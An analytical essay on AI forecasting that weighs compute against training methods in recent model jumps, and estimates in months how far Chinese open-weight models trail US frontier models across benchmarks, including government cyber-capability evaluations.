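Epoch AI attributes the choice to the new reasoning methods, which made tripling post-training compute at least as helpful as tripling pretraining compute, even though pretraining had typically used a hundred times as much. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, which makes every experiment slower and more expensive, and OpenAI also needed practice tasks that it had not yet built. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5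 since 2023. Epoch infers all this from outside OpenAI, which may have had other reasons, such as the cost of serving a larger model.

A rule based on compute can fail badly for a single generation. Epoch AI compared the last two major steps using METR's time horizons. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, with nearly 70 times the compute, which is about a sevenfold gain per tenfold increase in compute. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, with probably less than ten times the compute. The regressions above put the gain at between 3.2 and 5 times per tenfold increase, which would have predicted at most a fivefold gain for GPT-5. Something other than the size of the training run must have supplied at least another factor of five, most likely reasoning training and the longer answers that come with it.

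Epoch also compared the two steps on well-known benchmarks and found large gains both times. It had to use different tests for each step because, before GPT-5 appeared, models were already scoring near the maximum on the tests where GPT-3 could score at all. It also chose tests on which the earlier model struggled, which leave the most room for improvement. The comparison supports the claim that GPT-5 was a major advance, but it can't show which step was larger.

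Compute still mattered to OpenAI. Its research spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went to experiments. Companies also could not keep improving models for long by adding small amounts of compute to the training that follows pretraining. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase that compute tenfold every four months, so it would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but we can't tell from their test results whether that prediction was right, because GPT-5 had already improved greatly without a larger training run.

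### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump of unknown cause

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been rising along a nearly straight line, at 13.6 points a year. The system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. At the old rate, Anthropic would have reached the same score about five months later.

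Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 itself was larger. In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026), Greenblatt read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 152.6 for Opus 4.6 and 161.0 for Mythos Preview. That 8.4-point difference is more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Greenblatt estimated about eight months, because some of the improvement seemed to lie outside the benchmarks.

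Anthropic also tried to measure whether its progress had accelerated by fitting one line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the second period began. The highest ratio comes from starting that period at Opus 4.6, which leaves two models for the later line. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

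Opus 4.7 arrived nine days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic conceded that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because Anthropic had made it larger. This pair is the closest thing to a natural experiment among these releases, because one company launched two models of different sizes almost together. The larger one scored between four and five points higher. But Anthropic may have used different methods for the two, and may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs.

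#### The jump in cyber-security

Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cyber-security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

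In Anthropic's early tests, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made a formal test of the task, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, so much of the difference in score came from whether a model could exploit those two. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when those two flaws were removed.

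Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Those failures would have given an observer little warning of Mythos Preview's success. But a model with a true success rate as high as 26% could plausibly fail ten times in a row, so the contrast with any one earlier model is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it seems.

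It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These organisations had received access through a programme that offered up to $100 million in free use, so some of the increase may reflect greater effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

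Epoch also found that people who disagreed about the model had sometimes tested different versions. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The two presumably shared the same pretraining. If so, later training alone took the model from roughly matching a competitor to clearly beating it.

#### Guesses about its compute

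Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. Greenblatt first guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total supply of chips, then lowered his estimate to around 5 × 10²⁶. A commenter defended the higher figure by calculating that a 300-megawatt site could hold about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform up to 4 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, they would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June 2026, and possibly for GPT-5.5. The commenter's calculation shows how much compute a company of Anthropic's size could use, which may be more than Anthropic used for the earlier model.

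Even if we knew exactly how much compute Mythos Preview used, we couldn't calculate the size of the step, because Opus 4.6's compute is also unknown. If Opus 4.6 used 10²⁶ FLOP, the two guesses for Mythos Preview would mean a tenfold or a fivefold step. At Ho and colleagues' rate of about ten index points per tenfold step, a tenfold step would add about ten points and a fivefold step about seven. The observed gain of 8.4 lies between them, so we can't use it to choose between the guesses. Anthropic's points also may not be equivalent to Epoch's.

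Anthropic instead attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, and says the details are too sensitive to publish. Greenblatt expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the improvement. Both may be right, but the difference matters to a rival that lacks chips, because it could still copy a new method but wouldn't benefit from knowing that Anthropic used more compute.

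Greenblatt's case also shows that a forecaster can get the size of a jump roughly right and still mispredict its practical effects. Greenblatt recalls expecting Mythos Preview to bring six or seven months of progress, but did not write this down. Greenblatt's published forecasts were for practical quantities, such as how much the model would speed up engineers. After the announcement, Greenblatt judged several of them too low because they had not properly accounted for the expected progress. Greenblatt raised the estimate for the length of task that the model could complete 80% of the time from about 2.5 hours to 3.5.

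### Separating compute from everything else

The steps for which there is some measurement differ in what changed besides compute:

| Step | Increase in training compute | Measured gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | nearly 70-fold | 36 times the time horizon | methods, text, later training |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | probably under tenfold | 25 times the time horizon | reasoning training, longer answers |
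| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | unknown (tenfold from GPT-4) | 2.7 times the odds on two tests | GPT-4o had more refined later training |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 10- to 15-fold | large, but without a common measure | xAI caught up on methods |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | undisclosed | about 8 index points | unpublished research advances |

The gains in the table do not rise with the increases in compute. The measures differ and the other changes were large, so this doesn't show that compute has little effect. Redwood Research judged in May 2025 that most of the previous two years' progress had come from better methods, and that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. Gains from better training text are especially hard to classify. If a company pays people to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the gain comes neither from more compute nor from a more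 efficient algorithm, and a rival would have to pay for the same work itself.

Compute used for answering can also look like a gain from training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and it scored 65, the top result on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that it generated 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median model. An average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the lead would remain if every model had the same budget. Price is not a reliable sign of a larger training run either, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced better results and a lower price per token than the previous version's.

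The apparent size of a step also depends on the user's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Fable 5.2 no better for most everyday purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Karpathy's difficulty with GPT-4.5 may have had a similar cause, since a reader comparing two good answers to an ordinary question is mostly judging style.

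Companies also choose which models to release, so a large run that disappoints may never become public. OpenAI removed the line expressing its doubts about GPT-4.5 from the system card, which nearly kept those doubts out of the public record. The average gain across released models will therefore tend to overstate the gain a developer can expect from its next run.

A developer could remove most of these problems by training a second model whenever it trains one with ten times the compute of its last model. The second model would use the same new methods but only the old amount of compute. The difference between the two new models would show the effect of compute, and the difference between the lower-compute model and the old one would show the effect of better methods. The second model would add only about a tenth to the compute needed for the large run. The developer would also need to record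 the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately and say which it had increased.

Both models would then need to take the same tests, at several budgets for answering, on tasks hard enough that neither gets nearly everything right. Measuring rare successes, like those on Cooling Tower, would take far more than ten attempts. The developer would have to register its forecast before the large run ended, and repeat at least the small run to see how much results vary by chance. Developers probably do some of this already, because they use small runs to plan large ones. Government testers could check the result without learning the training recipe if they had access to both models and could confirm how much compute was used to train each one.

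Such a test would measure one step, and conditions may differ for the next. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest runs of 2028 will use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its figure for Mythos 5, and that a design change will double the value of that compute. But it estimates that developers will then have less than a quarter of the text such a run needs, and it leaves open how much of the benefit would survive the shortage.

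## Tests of rivals' released models

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign government can download and test them on its own computers. Testers can give every model the same questions, tools and budget, and can include questions that no developer has seen. Such tests provide more direct evidence about a rival than estimates based on chips or spending, but they cover only released models. Even so, estimates of how far a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lags behind the American frontier range from two to eight months.

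### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro did about as well as the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests in April 2026 and concluded that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of them, PortBench and a private part of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, were held out, though a few outsiders may have seen the private ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and the maximum amount of thinking. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the poor results on other benchmarks.

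| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private part (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
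| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's overall lead of 460 points means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about a 7% chance.

That lead comes mostly from three tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than 7 points on any of the other six tests. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of those. An evaluator who had run only those six tests would probably have agreed with DeepSeek that V4 Pro matched a two-month-old model.

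The mathematics tests were too easy to separate these models, since all three scored above 90%. FrontierScience was hard enough to show a large gap, since even GPT-5.5 scored only 79%, but V4 Pro was just 5 points behind. V4 Pro therefore seems to have been close to the frontier in science and well behind it in hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and some programming work. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

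The size of the lag therefore depends on CAISI's choice to weight its five fields equally. CAISI gave V4 Pro only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so if the same weights apply to these nine tests alone, the three on which it did worst carry half the total weight. The hacking score was also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the other results with its statistical model.

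The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on a German technology news site, objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It interprets CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and points out that an index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. CAISI's text puts the American lead at roughly eight months, but doesn't say that the lead is growing.

CAISI reports that it committed to the whole test suite beforehand, which rules out choosing tests because their results made DeepSeek look bad. The suite could still have favored American models from the start, and CAISI itself built two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

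Tests by the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), give CAISI some support. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. UK AISI also tested V4 Pro on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4 Pro and was not at the frontier in hacking at the time.

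V4 Pro was about five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long attack. UK AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has few simulated networks to run them on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan.

### Leads given as percentages

By contrast, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI states that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead as of March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model, Opus 4.6, had 1503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1464.

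On such a scale, a lead of 39 points implies this share of wins for the American model, leaving out ties:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

Voters would have a small but real preference for Opus 4.6, choosing it in about 56 of 100 comparisons, compared with 50 if the two models were equal.

The 2.7% is the 39-point lead divided by a rating of 1464, and it is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Arena could add 1000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the lead would become 1.6%. Subtracting 1000 points would make it 8.4%. In both cases, Opus 4.6 would still win 56% of the time. The same division on CAISI's scale would give GPT-5.5 an equally meaningless 58% lead over V4 Pro.

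Even the 56% covers only prompts from Arena's visitors, and two good models may both answer most of those well. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a model may rank highly partly because it was adapted to Arena, since developers can test several versions there and train on Arena data. Its report does support the narrower claim that the gap between the two countries was less than twice the gap between two American companies, since Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by 22 points.

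In October 2026 Chinese media reported that the American lead over China in AI had fallen to a record low of 3%. In *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), the Shanghai news site 观察者网 attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and the best model, one of Anthropic's, scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of Anthropic's score. The same analysts had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

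A percentage lead makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means no success. But LiveBench also has a maximum score, and the leaders are approaching it. If the scores are success rates, Anthropic's model succeeded 3% more often than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which failed 14% more often (18.9% of the time, against 16.6%). As both models near the maximum, the percentage gap in successes has to shrink, even if the gap in failures does not. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea also warned that such rankings change, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

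China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported both the 3% and Stanford's 2.7% without naming the test behind either. It quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put China about two to three months behind. It also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considered Chinese models comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to what CAISI found.

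### Counting the lag in months

Epoch AI measures in months how far Chinese models lag American ones. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher on the ECI. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averages seven months, as mentioned earlier, and ranges from 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was more than eight months.

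Measured this way, the gap grows by one day each day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Headlines written on release day therefore report the gap at a low point, while an average over all days also includes the time between releases.

Epoch's estimate of seven months and Stanford HAI's phrase "effectively closed" seem to differ more in how they describe the gap than in how large they take it to be. Stanford's figures show the best American rating on Arena rising from 1405 in February 2025 to 1503 in March 2026, or 98 points in 13 months. At that rate, the 39-point gap equals about five months, though this conversion is rough because it uses only two dates.

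Epoch AI's estimate of the lag depends on its rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. It estimated a four-month lag for the open-weight models of 2026 by counting an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag grew to six months when it required the open model to score strictly higher. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier rises by about 14 ECI points a year, and at that pace the average difference of 8 points would make the lag seven months.

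The lenient rule doesn't count two models as different when the scores can't distinguish them. But it also shortens the measured lag when the scores are less certain, so a model with few test results could appear to catch up sooner. Epoch adds that its figure may also be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and because American companies don't release all their best models.

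Open-weight and Chinese models overlap but are not identical groups. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, nearly closed the gap between open and closed models on Arena in August 2024. This probably helps explain why Epoch's average lag for open models up to October 2025 was only three months, compared with seven for Chinese models over roughly the same period.

### Kimi K3: first in one test, far behind in another

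Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers and AI leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

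On Arena's ranking for front-end code, the visible part of websites, Kimi K3 scored 1679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1631. That gap corresponds to K3 winning about 57% of comparisons, and is slightly larger than the American lead that Stanford HAI had described as effectively closed. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of nine evaluations, behind Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

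Kimi K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks in which models work through thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model. Private questions therefore don't always widen the gap, even though V4 Pro did badly on PortBench.

In mathematics, by contrast, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set written by expert mathematicians, while some American models solved close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites these results from Epoch AI.

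The gap in hacking was just as wide. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American governments. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from websites. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes.

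| Result | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken to the final stage | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the American models' average score and the final-stage result for GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai. The article suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, in which Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking.

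The two institutes call these results preliminary. Moonshot's arrangements for running the model limited them to a few tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 also completed the full attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 could therefore sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network once it had a foothold. A real network would be harder, because the simulated one has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

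The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know which country has the more capable model. But the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks. Compared with the American models, Kimi K3 might therefore have been more useful to a criminal limited to public models than these scores suggest.

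#### One analyst's calculation

The day after Kimi K3's release, scaling01 began to estimate how many months it lagged American models. This requires a score for Kimi K3, release dates for American models with similar scores, and a rule for placing Kimi K3 between them. scaling01 found the American models that scored just below and just above Kimi K3 and counted the time since each came out.

On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

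Epoch had not yet published an ECI for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the available test results and got 155.5. This put the model between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Those dates are 5.3 and 4.4 months before 16 July.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 put Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies until they reached that score. The central estimates were 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai, both a little under nine months after Mythos Preview came out in April. The 90% ranges were 7.1 to 10.6 months for Moonshot and 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai.

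scaling01 trusts the ECI more. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and the index takes no account of how difficult each test is. This is a good reason to prefer the ECI for general ability, though a company that wants a programming assistant might reasonably prefer the other.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the spacing between two American releases. Kimi K3's own score had a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's data from that spring, those values are close to the scores of GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Counting from those dates gives a lag of three to seven months. In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Mowshowitz estimated less formally that the lag was at least four months, and most likely six.

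### Results since August 2026

Neither of Epoch's averages includes Kimi K3, because one ends in December 2025 and the other in May 2026. CAISI's most recent evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be its joint one with UK AISI, which CAISI last updated on 12 August. The main new evidence comes from Britain.

UK AISI's estimates have come down slowly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, using other organisations' data. In UK AISI's own hacking tests, the lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said the lag might be only five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, based on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched models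 released four months before it on short tasks, and it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on The Last Ones.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) says the gap has "broadly held" since July. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. The lag is therefore about four months measured to the model's release, or five measured to the release of its weights.

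The match is approximate. On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, either model could be twice as reliable as the other.

Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network. Six days earlier, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network built so far, presumably the same one. Moonshot had caught up with the best American models of June, but the best American models had improved by December.

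These results also partly test scaling01's forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the successor to Mythos Preview in hacking six to seven months after Mythos Preview came out, slightly before the earliest date in the forecast's 90% range for Moonshot. But the forecast concerned general ability, so success in one field doesn't refute it. The result does show that a gap in hacking can close quickly, since the same tests of Kimi K3 in July had seemed to put Moonshot far behind.

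### Where the disagreements come from

The estimates for V4 Pro and Kimi K3 let us separate some of the causes, because in several cases only one thing changed.

| Model | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine tests | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | more than 7 |
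| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index, nearest models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index, fitted curves | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, fitted lines | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, time to reach Mythos Preview | 6.6–12.5 |

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. When scaling01 switched from Artificial Analysis's index to the ECI but kept the same model, date and rule, the estimate more than tripled. Developers' own lists of test results are the least reliable guide. Moonshot published results on 35 tests for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests measured agent tasks or vision, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

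Fitting curves changes the estimated lag less. A curve through all the leading models reduces the effect of which company released a model last, but it also treats a real breakthrough as noise. For Kimi K3, fitted curves added about one month to the lag on the ECI and nearly one and a half on Artificial Analysis's index. They affect forecasts much more. scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on the ECI.

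Measuring the gap by release dates assumes that companies publish each model as soon as they have it. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff already had a version of Mythos Preview, would add six weeks to the forward-looking gap. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States may hide about another month of the American lead. If American companies start holding models back for longer, the measured gap will shrink even if Chinese companies progress no faster.

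Accounting for cost can raise or lower the estimate of how far rivals lag. At advertised prices, a full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. If each of those had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 90%. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if V4 Pro could never complete an essential step, but where it sometimes succeeds, it would appear less far behind at equal cost than at equal tokens.

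Kimi K3 costs about as much per task as the newest American models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its average cost at $0.94 a task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4 Pro. On AA-Briefcase, it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Mowshowitz adds that all its published scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. Kimi K3 may therefore appear closer to the frontier partly because it gives longer answers.

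The evaluator's interest is harder to measure, because it mostly affects which tests and headlines the evaluator chooses. DeepSeek and Moonshot want customers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one.

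CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro reached the opposite result on cost, finding it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven tests. CAISI would probably not have made this a key finding if it only wanted to promote American models, so the charge of bias is weaker than CAISI's position suggests. Outsiders still can't fully check the eight-month figure because PortBench is private, but anyone, including Moonshot, can rerun ExploitBench, the public test on which Kimi K3 did so badly.

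## Estimating a rival from its inputs and hidden work

Testers can evaluate only the models a rival has released. To judge anything else, an outside analyst has to start with inputs such as chips, electricity and money, estimate how much training compute they allow, and guess how good a model that compute could produce. The rival may also keep its best models to itself, or use AI to improve its methods faster than an analyst would expect from its inputs.

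### Counting a rival's compute

Estimates based on hardware all end with the same multiplication:

training compute = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × training time

The methods differ mainly in how they count the chips. Analysts can add up deliveries if they have sales records, or, if they know how much power a data centre can draw, divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the cooling. Where nobody publishes the power figure, they can estimate it from satellite images, because the cooling equipment and substations outside a building indicate how much heat and current it can handle. The images don't show which chips are inside, who is using them or what for.

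Errors in the inputs multiply. The 300-megawatt calculation for Anthropic in an earlier section allowed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 40% of top speed and a three-month run, and gave 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if the number of chips is right, the chips could run at 30% to 50% of top speed, the run could last two to four months, and it could use half the site or all of it. The answer then lies anywhere between 3 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a nearly sevenfold range. An analyst who assumes Nvidia chips will also overestimate the compute of a site full of Huawei's, because Huawei's systems do less computing per unit of power than comparable American ones.

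An analyst can estimate training compute without knowing the hardware by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is equivalent to training on about 18 trillion tokens. If the developer publishes the model's size but not the amount of training text, the analyst has to guess the amount of text. A total parameter count is less useful than the number used for each token, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. If it uses 60 to 150 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 to 40 trillion tokens, its training compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before any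 reinforcement learning.

Even the size of a closed model is a guess. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times its figure for R1, but Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative because it is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little compute on the later training.

An analyst with no information about a particular model can estimate its training compute by extending the industry's trend. Epoch AI tried this on past models, starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of four- to fivefold a year. The method gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for that of December 2023. Epoch separately estimates 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released that March, and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December.

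The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch derived the growth rate partly from those same models. Using only data up to June 2020, it would have had to allow for growth of three- to sevenfold a year, which puts GPT-4's training compute between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a tenfold range. Growth over short periods is also hard to measure. Epoch's central estimate for notable models between February 2022 and May 2024 is 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. And a Chinese company under export controls may not follow the industry's trend.

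These errors are large compared with the lags analysts want to measure. If frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the implied lag by eight to ten months, which is more than the seven-month average lag Epoch reports for Chinese models.

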